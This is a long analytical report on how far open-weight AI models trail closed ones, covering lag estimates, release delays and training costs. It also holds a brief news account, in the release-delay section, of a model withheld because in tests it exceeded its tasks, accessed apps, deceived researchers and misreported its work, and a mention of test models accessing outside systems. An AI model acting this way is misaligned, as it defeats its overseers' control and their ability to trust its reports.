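GLM-5.1 scored 0.06 points below GPT-5. If it had scored 0.1 points higher, its lag would have been 4.6 months instead of 8.0. A difference that small isn't meaningful, so it makes sense to treat nearly equal scores as equal.

Epoch's 5% rule always resolves doubt in favor of the open-weight model, so the less certain the scores are, the more closed models an open-weight model appears to have matched. For example, CAISI estimated Kimi K3's cyber ability from one benchmark of 41 tasks, so that result has a wider margin of error than other models' results. Under Epoch's rule, that uncertainty would make Kimi K3's lag look shorter. The six-month figure is therefore a better central estimate of the lag on the ECI, and four months is closer to a lower bound.

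A rough reconstruction from the leading models' scores gives an average gap of 8.1 points and a lag of about 7 months under the stricter rule, compared with Epoch's 8 points and 6 months. We could also divide the gap by the rate at which the best closed score rises, as fitting trend lines does. That score rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 to 159.4 for GPT-5.5 Pro in 8.5 months, or about 1.1 points a month. At that rate, an 8-point gap is a lag of a little over 7 months.

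Epoch's results also don't show that the lag grew between 2025 and 2026. The October 2025 estimate was headlined as 3 months, but the calculation gave 3.5, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3. Epoch also calculated it differently, by averaging the horizontal distance between the two frontiers over all score levels instead of over days. That estimate also allowed for uncertainty, so it counted DeepSeek-V2, with 125 points, as having caught up with GPT-4, which had 126. It treated Llama 3.1 405B as level with the best closed model of its time, while Raschka puts it 71 days behind.

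### Does the catch-up time halve?

SemiAnalysis argues that one continuous scale is a mistake, because developers improve on each benchmark until it no longer separates models. It divides the history of language models into three eras, each with its own four benchmarks. Within an era, it scales the results on each benchmark so that the best is 100, then averages the four scaled scores. It then measures how long open-weight developers took to match the closed model that began the era.

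In the first era, which SemiAnalysis calls early scaling, the closed model to match was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 75.7. Llama 2 70B scored only 39.9 in 2023, and Llama 3.1 405B passed GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024. That was 17 months after GPT-3.5 Turbo reached the API in March 2023, or 20 months after ChatGPT launched. The reasoning era began with o1-preview, and a new version of R1 caught up with it 8.5 months later, in May 2025. In the current, agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months. SemiAnalysis concludes that the catch-up time halves with each era and calls the trend "remarkably consistent".

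The catch-up time seems to have fallen, but three eras are too few to establish a halving. The size of the latest drop also depends on which closed model is chosen to begin the agentic era. The catch-up time fell by 44% from the previous era with Opus 4.5, but by 29% with GPT-5.2. SemiAnalysis prefers Opus 4.5 because experts regard it as the first reliable agent, although GPT-5.2 scored higher on SemiAnalysis's own tests.

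The choice of tests matters as much. R1 matched o1-preview after 4.3 months on several of the benchmarks in the 17-benchmark analysis, but the catch-up took 8.5 months on SemiAnalysis's tests. If 4.3 months were used for the reasoning era, the catch-up time would not have fallen in the agentic era.

SemiAnalysis also measures how long open-weight models take to match the model that began each era, not how far they trail the current best closed model. When the new R1 caught up with o1-preview in May 2025, OpenAI and Google had already released the stronger o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Open-weight developers can therefore match the first model of each new era faster without getting any closer to the best closed model.

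### Comparing the estimates

Most recent estimates concern general ability or cyber skills. One of the newest, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses a version of the ECI for cyber capabilities.

| Source | Date | Domain and tests | Method | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | general; many benchmarks | ECI, average over score levels since 2023 | 3 months |
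| Epoch AI | May 2026 | general; many benchmarks | ECI, average over days since January | 4 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | five domains; public and private benchmarks | IRT, DeepSeek V4 Pro matched to GPT-5 | about 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | general; public and private benchmarks | IRT, GLM-5.2 matched to GPT-5.2 | about 6 months, from release dates |
| AISI | July 2026 | cyber; 70 short tasks and simulated network attacks | closed model with the most similar results | 4 to 7 months |
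| SemiAnalysis | August 2026 | agentic work; four benchmarks | time to pass the first closed model of the era | 4.8 or 6 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | cyber; Epoch's Cyber ECI | GLM-5.3 compared with the earlier closed frontier | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | general; Artificial Analysis Progress Index | first closed model to reach Kimi K3.1 Pro's score | 64 days at the weights' release, 93 days on December 3 |

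Other figures fall in the same range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. In September 2026, Mozilla estimated a lag of three to six months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The nine-month figure in that article is a forecast of the lag that export controls and defences against distillation could produce.

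The counting rule explains part of the difference between CAISI's eight months and Epoch's four. CAISI matched V4 Pro to GPT-5 and counted from GPT-5's release. Epoch would count from when a better closed model was released. If that model was Gemini 3 Pro on CAISI's scale, as it was on Epoch's, CAISI's match would give 5.2 months under Epoch's rule, even before allowing for uncertainty in the scores.

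Estimates of V4 Pro's lag range from two months to eight. DeepSeek's results put it level with closed models about two months older, AISI's short cyber tasks put it level with Claude Opus 4.5, which is five months older, and CAISI's tests put it level with GPT-5. The rule can't explain this range, because all three lags are measured from the matched model's release. The differences must come from the tests, including whether they are public or private, and from the choice of match, which can be a matter of judgement. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reads AISI's results as placing V4 Pro between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which came out 5 and 8.5 months before it.

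Raschka's estimate is the shortest partly because he counts from the day an unusually strong open-weight model became available. The lag also looks small beside the 18-point gap on the Intelligence Index that Tom's Hardware reported in November, with Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 65. Both figures can be right if closed models have improved quickly in the past few months, though they also come from different indices.

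The testers agree much more closely on GLM-5.2. CAISI and SemiAnalysis used different benchmarks, and both found that it had reached the level of GPT-5.2, which is about six months older. On cyber skills, CAISI and AISI both matched it to Claude Opus 4.6, which is 4.3 months older. Only AISI's simulated network attacks gave a longer lag, almost 7 months behind Opus 4.5, and AISI considers that weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests.

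## How unreleased and restricted models change the gap

Except for Amodei's estimate, the lags in months compare release dates. Developers have their models for some time before releasing them, so the gap between laboratories may be larger or smaller than the gap between their released models. Raschka cautions that this applies to his own estimate, since laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

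### Correcting a lag for release delays

Suppose a closed developer first has a model of a certain ability at time T(c) and releases it d(c) months later. An open-weight developer first has an equally capable model at time T(o) and publishes the weights d(o) months later. The public lag is the difference between the two release dates:

L(public) = [T(o) + d(o)] − [T(c) + d(c)]

The lag between the laboratories is T(o) − T(c), which gives

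L(labs) = L(public) + d(c) − d(o)

Suppose a closed developer finishes a model in January and releases it in April. An open-weight developer finishes an equally capable model in July and publishes the weights in August. The public lag is 4 months, but the models were finished 4 + 3 − 1 = 6 months apart.

The correction is negative if the open-weight developer waits longer before release. With the same four-month public lag, if the closed developer waited two weeks and the open-weight developer waited two months, the gap between them would be only 4 + 0.5 − 2 = 2.5 months. Open-weight developers have a reason to wait because they can't recall weights that people have downloaded. A closed developer can add a filter or withdraw a model after launch. Open-weight developers may also want to sell access for a while before other companies can host the model.

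Amodei's estimate of a 7 to 10 month gap for DeepSeek-V3 already accounts for delays between training and release, because he counted from training dates. The release dates are six months apart, so his estimate implies that Anthropic held the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 1 to 4 months longer before release than DeepSeek held V3. Outsiders can confirm the release dates but not this difference in holding time.

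A change in release delays can also be mistaken for a change in the developers' relative progress. Suppose an open-weight developer stays 6 months behind a closed developer and always publishes its models half a month after finishing them. If the closed developer waits one month to release its models, the public lag is 5.5 months. If it starts waiting three months, the public lag falls to 3.5 months, although neither developer has become faster or slower.

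### How long developers hold their models

The public record mostly gives only the minimum delay between when a model was built and when it was released. When a developer or tester reports a result from an unreleased model, the model must have existed by then, but it may be much older.

| Model | Earliest public evidence | Public release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | outside test in March 2026 | June 9 (Claude Fable 5, a related model) | at least 10 weeks |
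| GPT-6 Astra | results published August 1 | September 3 | at least 33 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | reports in late September | never; GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 | at least 7 weeks |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | result announced in September | no date given by October 6 | unknown |
| Kimi K3 | service launched July 16 | weights on July 27 | at least 11 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | service launched October 23 | weights on November 4 | at least 12 days |

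Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, but METR evaluated an early version in March. Fable 5 was generally available by June 9, a date calculated from Raschka's count. Anthropic described Fable 5 in the same system card as Claude Mythos 5, which suggests that it belongs to the same class as Mythos Preview. The ten-week figure in the table is based on the assumption that Fable 5 was at least as capable as Mythos Preview.

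OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits its proofs to an internal version of Astra. OpenAI must have had the model before August 1, because staff and the model had prepared the manuscripts and computer-checked proofs by that date. A month later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model met the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities, so its release required stronger safeguards.

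That month could have changed a published lag. Raschka counts Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag from September 1, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1. If OpenAI had released Astra on August 1, and it already matched Fable 5.1 on his index, the lag would have been 95 days. But Astra may not have matched Fable 5.1 by then, because OpenAI could have improved it during August.

GPT-6.1 Astra never entered the public comparison because OpenAI cancelled its release. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model was planned for October and was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. In internal tests, it ignored instructions, went beyond its assigned tasks and tried to deceive researchers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports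 that OpenAI said it had held the model back because the model fell short on staying within its authorization and on telling users what work it had done.

A shelved model has no release date, so we can only measure its delay up to the public release of a model with the same ability. GPT-6.2 Astra may have been that model for GPT-6.1 Astra, but outsiders can't check because they have no scores for GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models for a time and resumed only after cutting off their internet access, so a long hold doesn't prove that the laboratory was pulling further ahead in the meantime.

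The open-weight delays in the table cover only the time between Moonshot's launch of a service and its publication of the weights. They leave out how long Moonshot had K3 or K3.1 Pro before launch, which nobody outside the company knows. Moonshot planned both delays in advance. When it launched K3.1 Pro, it promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to publish the weights by November 4, and it met that date. It published the K3 weights and a technical report on July 27, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026).

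Because all of these delays are minimums, we can't simply subtract one from another. If Anthropic had held Fable 5.1 for 33 days, as OpenAI held Astra, and Moonshot had held K3.1 Pro for only 12 days before publishing the weights, the lag between the laboratories would be 64 + 33 − 12 = 85 days. If Moonshot had instead held the finished model for two months, the lag would be about 37 days. The evidence shows that closed developers often hold models for at least a month or two, but not that they hold them longer than open-weight developers do.

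It is also hard to say when a developer "has" a model. K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more training after the initial stage, so Moonshot presumably had intermediate versions between July and October. The relevant date is when one of them first reached the final score, but developers don't publish that date.

Open-weight developers may hold back abilities as well as models. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. By Moonshot's own figures, the published model solves 81% of a hard cyber test and an unrestricted version solves 90.5%, so the published weights fail twice as often. For this skill, the gap between closed and open-weight laboratories is smaller than the gap between a closed laboratory and the best downloadable weights.

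### What Mythos Preview adds to the gap

Restricted access let outsiders put an unreleased model in the same table as open-weight ones. In July, CAISI published scores for Mythos Preview beside GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and two closed models on general sale, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The third column of scores gives the better of those two:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Best released closed model | Mythos Preview |
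|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | – | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3 | 32 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | 41.7 | 43.8 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 83.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 91.4 | 90.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

Including Mythos Preview, a restricted model, makes a large difference only on ExploitBench, where the gap to GLM-5.2 grows from 19 points to 36. On PortBench, Mythos Preview leads V4 Pro by 36 points, but GPT-5.5 already leads it by 34, and the two-point difference is well within the margin of error. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, GPQA Diamond and two of the three mathematics sets, a released model scored higher than Mythos Preview, so including it does not widen the gap.

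By July, the public could buy most of the capabilities CAISI measured in Mythos Preview, but not its ability to develop exploits. Customers also got the closed models with filters that were off in CAISI's tests.

The table also shows why d(c) varies from skill to skill. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, at most eight weeks after METR's test of Mythos Preview, and it did about as well as Mythos Preview on PortBench. At that level of skill, the public delay ended in April, even though Anthropic's model was still restricted. The delay lasted longer on ExploitBench, because GPT-5.5 was far behind Mythos Preview. Using only one company's delay can therefore give the wrong answer. To correct a lag for the closed frontier as a whole, we should count from when the first laboratory has an ability until any closed developer first releases a model with it.

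CAISI got its six-month lag for GLM-5.2 by matching the model to GPT-5.2, so Mythos Preview doesn't change that figure. The relevant delay is how long OpenAI had GPT-5.2 before releasing it in December 2025.

### Judging a model by its outputs

Outsiders know OpenAI's mathematics model only by what it has produced. In September, OpenAI said that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about equations of fluid flow. On October 6, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI released many more results from what it calls an internal frontier model. The collection has 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

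Contamination is a much smaller worry with new proofs than with benchmark scores, because a model can't have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody had solved. Many of the proofs are also written in Lean, which lets a computer check each step. A correct proof shows that OpenAI's model, with whatever help it had, could solve that problem.

A published Lean proof from an unreleased model doesn't show how much better the model is than an open-weight one. Suppose the closed model proves a certain theorem in 20% of attempts and an open-weight model in 1%. With 22 attempts, the open-weight model would also have about a 20% chance of proving it, since 1 − 0.99²² ≈ 0.20. Lean makes it easy to discard the failures, so the published proof would look the same in both cases. Without the number of attempts, a reader can't tell a strong model from a weaker one that had more tries.

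When OpenAI announced ten results from Astra in August, it estimated that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in total at the API prices of its Sol model. Willison (2026) read this as a price for each problem and noted that OpenAI did not say how many problems it had tried without success. If the model had failed on 90 others at the same cost, the total cost would have been $20,000 and the success rate 10%. Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, concluded that nobody outside OpenAI knew how much better Astra was at mathematics than the released Fable and Sol models.

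OpenAI documented the October release better. It published estimates of the computing used and the number of problems attempted, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. It gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, so if each of the 372 families answers one problem, the model solved about one in eleven. Most results followed a fixed procedure and used, on average, as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. If each of the 4,000 problems used that much, the total was equivalent to 12,000 hours, or about 17 hours per manuscript.

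To measure the gap, someone would have to give the same 4,000 problems to an open-weight model with a similar amount of computing. Using only the problems that OpenAI's model solved would be unfair, because its score on them is 100% by definition. The comparison also becomes less reliable with time, because later models may have the published proofs in their training data.

The amount of human help is harder to measure than the number of attempts. In August, people prepared the manuscripts together with Astra, though OpenAI says the system generated the mathematical arguments. In October, someone edited the paper on the Riemann zeta function for readability, according to the Free Press Journal. Editing a finished proof matters little for judging a model's ability, but choosing promising problems or suggesting an approach could matter a great deal. An expert could give an open-weight model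 the same help.

A challenge set by outsiders gives a cleaner result. In February, eleven mathematicians published First Proof, a set of ten unpublished problems from their own research, and allowed a week to solve them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company ran an internal model on all ten. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* reports that OpenAI first claimed six solutions and then withdrew one. OpenAI could not choose the problems or leave its failures out of the total, and anyone could give the same ten to an open-weight model. But ten problems are too few for a precise comparison, and the withdrawn claim shows why experts need to check proofs that haven't been verified by computer.

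Because a benchmark has a fixed number of tasks, the score in a system card shows how many the model failed as well as how many it passed. But customers can catch an exaggerated score only if the model goes on sale, so a score for an unreleased model deserves less trust.

Statements without scores are even less informative. In December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of, according to PTI's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). He could have said this about a slightly better model or a vastly better one, so his statement is almost no evidence about the size of the gap.

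Developers may also keep a model's most striking outputs secret. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* reports that OpenAI's chief research officer told staff in a message to stop using the company's models on mathematics that could break encryption. OpenAI has not confirmed the message. Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography with results from unreleased Claude models. A lack of published results in a dangerous field is therefore only weak evidence that a developer's models are bad at it.

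### Buyers, forecasters and governments

A buyer needs to know the gap between released models, with their ordinary safeguards and prices. GPT-6.1 Astra was no use to a company choosing software in October, however capable it was. For buyers of open-weight models, the gap also depends on which release date matters to them. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind for a company that wanted to run it on its own servers, but 52 days behind for one willing to use Moonshot's service.

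Access to a service can be much less useful than the weights. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Other companies could not add capacity until they had the weights.

Forecasters need the gap between laboratories' internal models, because today's internal models are the best guide to next year's releases. They should give a range rather than a single number. If the public lag is 4 months, and the release delay is 1 to 3 months for closed models and half a month to 2 months for open-weight models, the internal gap could be 3 to 6.5 months.

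For some purposes, governments also need to know what the most capable unreleased models can do, because a model can do harm before its release and a comparison of released products would miss that danger. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported incidents in which test versions of their models accessed other organisations' systems online.

To measure how long defenders have to prepare for the danger from downloaded weights, governments should count from the day defenders first get access to the closed model. If a developer gives defenders access two months before general release, and a comparable open-weight model comes out four months after that release, defenders have six months to prepare. Restricting a model gives defenders extra time only if they are among the people allowed to use it.

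## What a training cost includes

A lag in months measures when developers reached a level of ability, but not what they paid to get there. In January 2025, DeepSeek's training cost drew at least as much attention as its models' scores. The company put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, and many people compared this with the billions that American AI companies were spending. If that comparison were fair, a closed developer's much larger budget would do little to keep it ahead.

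The comparison mixes two kinds of cost. A final-run cost covers only the computing used in the training run that produced the released model. A development cost also includes experiments, failed runs, data, staff and hardware. DeepSeek published a final-run cost, while the figures in the billions were companies' total spending.

### DeepSeek's $5.576 million

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800 chips, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, describe the H800 as having the same computing power as Nvidia's H100 but slower connections between chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists the hours for each stage and assumes a rent of $2 per chip per hour:

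| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training (predicting the next token in a huge body of text) | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer inputs | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training (learning to answer well) | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek had 2,048 chips in its cluster, so pre-training took about 54 days.

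Outsiders can check whether these hours fit the model's size and training data. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token: two to run the text through the network and four to work out how to adjust the weights. For V3 this gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Dividing by the hours of pre-training gives about 343 trillion operations per second for each chip. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists the H800's peak speed as 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 1,513 trillion with 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek's chips therefore ran at 35% of the 16-bit peak, or 23% of the 8-bit peak. The true utilisation is between the two, because DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for part of the arithmetic. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35% for pre-training on H800s, so DeepSeek's hours are plausible.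 If DeepSeek had claimed half as many hours, its chips would have had to run at 69% of the 16-bit peak or 45% of the 8-bit peak, which would be hard to believe.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) makes a similar check with its own formulas, which predict 2.5 million hours. DeepSeek reported 2.8 million.

Both checks rely on DeepSeek's token count, so they test only the ratio of tokens to hours. If DeepSeek had trained V3 on twice as many tokens for twice as many hours as it reported, the utilisation would be the same and the run would have cost about $11 million. Amodei accepts the $6 million figure in a footnote, with the same reservation about the token count. Since DeepSeek was advertising a low cost, any error is more likely to be an understatement.

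V3's figure is also less surprising when compared with that of another open-weight model. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours and performed about as well as V3 or worse, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). That is about 11 times as many hours as V3 took, but Llama also uses about 11 times as many parameters for every token: all of its 405 billion, compared with 37 billion for V3. If the two models were trained on similar amounts of text, V3's mixture-of-experts design accounts for nearly all of the difference in hours.

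### Rented chips and owned chips

DatacenterDynamics calls DeepSeek's figure imprecise because the company didn't rent the servers and did more than one training run. Ignoring the other runs makes the cost of V3 look too low. Using a rental price probably makes the final run look too expensive, because rent includes the cloud company's profit.

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimate what a run costs a developer that owns its chips. They count the value that the chips lose during the run:

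cost ≈ value per chip × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.32

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the yearly rate at which better chips reduce the value of old ones. Patel and colleagues put DeepSeek's total spending on servers at $1.6 billion for around 50,000 chips, or $32,000 per chip. At that price V3's run cost about $3.3 million, plus a little for electricity. For other models, Cottier and colleagues found that rental prices gave about twice the cost of owned hardware on average.

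The same run can therefore have very different costs:

| Accounting method | Cost of V3's final run |
|---|---|
| Loss in value of owned chips | $3.3 million |
| Rent at $1.50 an hour | $4.2 million |
| Rent at $2 an hour (DeepSeek's assumption) | $5.6 million |
| Rent at $3 an hour | $8.4 million |
| Buying all 2,048 chips | $66 million |

The purchase price of the hardware is what a newcomer would have to spend before it could start training. It overstates the cost of a single model, because the chips are still useful afterwards. For GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware cost $800 million to buy and the final training run cost $40 million.

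### Claude 3.5 Sonnet's "few $10M's"

Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet "cost a few $10M's to train" and declined to give an exact number. If "a few" means two to five, Sonnet cost $20 million to $50 million, or 4 to 9 times as much as V3.

That range assumes Anthropic also counted its computing at rental prices. If it counted only hardware depreciation, the rental equivalent could be twice as high, at $40 million to $100 million, or 7 to 18 times V3's cost. Amodei didn't say which method he used. Outsiders can't repeat the utilisation check on Sonnet because they don't know its size, how many tokens it was trained on or how long the run took.

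Amodei contrasts the cost of training one model with the much higher cost of research, so he probably means the cost of the final run. He doesn't say whether this includes post-training. Computing for post-training may have added little, since he writes that all developers were still spending little on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for good answers. But post-training can also require paying experts for examples and ratings, which computing costs don't include.

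The figure, like Amodei's training dates, may also apply to the June version of Sonnet rather than the October one. If Anthropic spent more on training the October version, "a few $10M's" may leave out part of the cost of achieving the coding lead.

The figure is still precise enough for Amodei's main point. He was denying that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions, which would imply a factor of several hundred. Even a factor of 18 is far below that. The figure is much less useful for measuring DeepSeek's efficiency, or for judging Amodei's claim that V3's cost was on trend, because factors of 4 and 18 would lead to quite different conclusions.

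### From the final run to the development cost

Cottier and colleagues give the best historical evidence on costs beyond the final training run. From the development of GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B, they estimated that the total computing for a model, including experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning, is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. Including this work raises their estimate of GPT-4's hardware cost from $40 million to $90 million.

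Pay for research staff, including company shares, accounted for 29 to 49% of the whole development cost, and electricity accounted for 2 to 6%. Cottier and colleagues' totals exclude the cost of acquiring data and of data-centre buildings.

In 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that training foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million, according to CTV News. If he meant GPT-4, he may have been describing the development cost, since $90 million of hardware plus the staff comes to well over $100 million. That would explain why his figure is higher than the $40 million estimate.

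More recent evidence suggests that research takes a larger share of computing. Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its computing budget in 2024. According to press reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training and $1.8 billion on running its models for users. It also recorded $1 billion for research computing, a cost it was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which gives $2 billion for research computing and, with training included, $5 billion for research and development.

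Epoch AI then estimated the final runs separately. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low values together give $130 million, and the high values give $1.2 billion. Over all the models that OpenAI released in about a year, Denain and Wu put final runs at 9.6% of research and development computing, or about $480 million. If the $1 billion was the whole research bill for 2024, the share would be 12%, so the accounting assumption doesn't change the result much.

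Two Chinese developers of open-weight models, MiniMax and Z.ai, show a similar pattern. They published their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. MiniMax had spent $141 million in a year on computing for research and development, and Z.ai had spent $216 million. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's total and 12.3% of Z.ai's.

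These shares mean that all research computing costs 4 to 10 times as much as the final runs, compared with 1.2 to 4 times in the older work. Cottier and colleagues tried to count only the computing behind one model, while Denain and Wu count everything a company spends on research, including models it never releases and work that may help later models. Denain and Wu also measure spending rather than operations, which raises their ratio because chips are idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

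Applying both sets of figures to V3 gives this ledger:

| Cost | In the $5.576 million? | Estimate for V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final run | yes | $5.6 million |
| Experiments and failed runs, with the older factor | no | $1 million to $17 million |
| Experiments and failed runs, with the company-wide shares | no | $19 million to $53 million |
| Research staff | no | $3 million to $56 million |
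| Data | no | unknown |

The two rows for experiments are alternatives. V3's development cost, excluding data, is $9 million to $44 million with the older factor and $35 million to $114 million with the company-wide shares. The higher range probably overstates V3's cost, because some of a company's research is for other models.

The staff estimate is especially uncertain because Cottier and colleagues used American pay. Patel and colleagues put DeepSeek's staff at about 150. At $330,000 each, the median pay in Cottier and colleagues' study, those employees would cost $50 million a year, though DeepSeek may pay less and not all of them worked on V3.

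If final runs also took 9.6% of Anthropic's research computing budget, a final run of $20 million to $50 million for Sonnet would imply a total of $210 million to $520 million. Comparing DeepSeek's whole development cost with the cost of Sonnet's final run would therefore be as misleading as comparing the cost of V3's final run with an American company's budget.

### DeepSeek's reported 50,000 chips

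In January 2025, much of the argument about DeepSeek's costs relied on a report that it had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100, the H800 and the weaker H20. Amodei cited the report, said he couldn't be certain it was true, and estimated that the chips cost about $1 billion. He concluded that DeepSeek's total spending as a company was "not vastly different" from that of American AI labs.

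Amodei isn't independent of Patel and colleagues on this number, since he credits SemiAnalysis for the mix of chips. Patel and colleagues believe DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, with many more H20s on order. They add that DeepSeek shared the chips with its parent, High-Flyer, which also used them for trading. Their estimate of $1.6 billion for servers, plus $944 million for operating them, therefore includes more than the cost of developing language models.

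Even if DeepSeek had 50,000 chips, that wouldn't show that V3 cost more than the company said. Running that many chips for a year gives 438 million chip-hours, and V3's final run used 0.6% of that. The share is 1.6% for the 20,000 H800s and H100s alone. Both shares are far below the 10 to 23% that final runs took at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. DeepSeek may have used most of its chips for trading, serving users or experiments, or received many of them too late to use in 2024. It may also have had far fewer than 50,000.

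### What R1 added

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the computing for each step of the training that turned V3's base model into R1. An experimental version, R1-Zero, took 512 H800s for about 198 hours, and R1 itself took the same chips for about 80 hours. Preparing example answers took another 5,000 chip-hours. At $2 an hour, this comes to

(512 × 198 + 512 × 80 + 5,000) × $2 ≈ $295,000

which matches the $294,000 that DeepSeek published with its paper in *Nature* in September 2025.

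*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) reports that training R1-Zero cost about $200,000 and raised its score on a high-school mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. Amodei had guessed in January that producing R1 from V3 was "probably very cheap", and the published cost supports that guess.

DeepSeek eventually reported that it used 512 chips to train R1, a quarter of the cluster that trained V3. The first version of the R1 paper didn't mention computing, and Patel and colleagues argued that DeepSeek had left it out because the amount would reveal more chips than the company wanted to admit. The published figure counts against that argument, although DeepSeek could have understated it.

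The $294,000 is easy to misuse because it leaves out the cost of the model that R1 started from. CTV News reported it alongside Altman's "much more" than $100 million, which suggests a ratio of at least 340. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* points out that the $294,000 comes on top of roughly $6 million for the base model. Including the base model brings the ratio down to about 17, but that ratio still compares the cost of two final training runs at DeepSeek with what may be OpenAI's whole development cost. The $294,000 also excludes DeepSeek's earlier trial of the method on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters.

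### Costs since DeepSeek-V3

Other developers of open models have also published computing figures, though often for different stages of training. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) collects several. The last column here applies DeepSeek's $2 an hour to all of them, although the chips differ:

| Model | Stated computing | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | 2.1 million H100 hours | $4.2 million |
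| Apertus-70B, a fully open Swiss model | about 6 million H200 hours | $12 million |
| MiniMax-M1, reinforcement learning only | 258,048 H800 hours | $0.5 million |

MiniMax-M1's reinforcement learning alone cost almost twice as much as all the training that DeepSeek added to make R1.

The training hours for gpt-oss are a poor guide to how much data it was trained on. The model uses about 5 billion parameters per token. If OpenAI had spent all 2.1 million hours on pre-training at 15 to 35% of the chips' peak speed, the model would have seen 37 trillion to 87 trillion tokens, far more than V3's 14.8 trillion. OpenAI may have used that much text, or it may have spent many of the hours on reinforcement learning, which uses chips much less efficiently. OpenAI's statement that it trained on "trillions of tokens" is consistent with both possibilities.

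The K2-Horizon models are fully open, so outsiders can examine the data. *K2-Horizon* reports that the largest model uses 23.6 billion parameters per token and was trained on about 17 trillion tokens before post-training. That comes to 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, or 73% of V3's total. If the K2 Team used its chips as efficiently as DeepSeek did, this training would take about 2 million H800 hours and cost $3.9 million.

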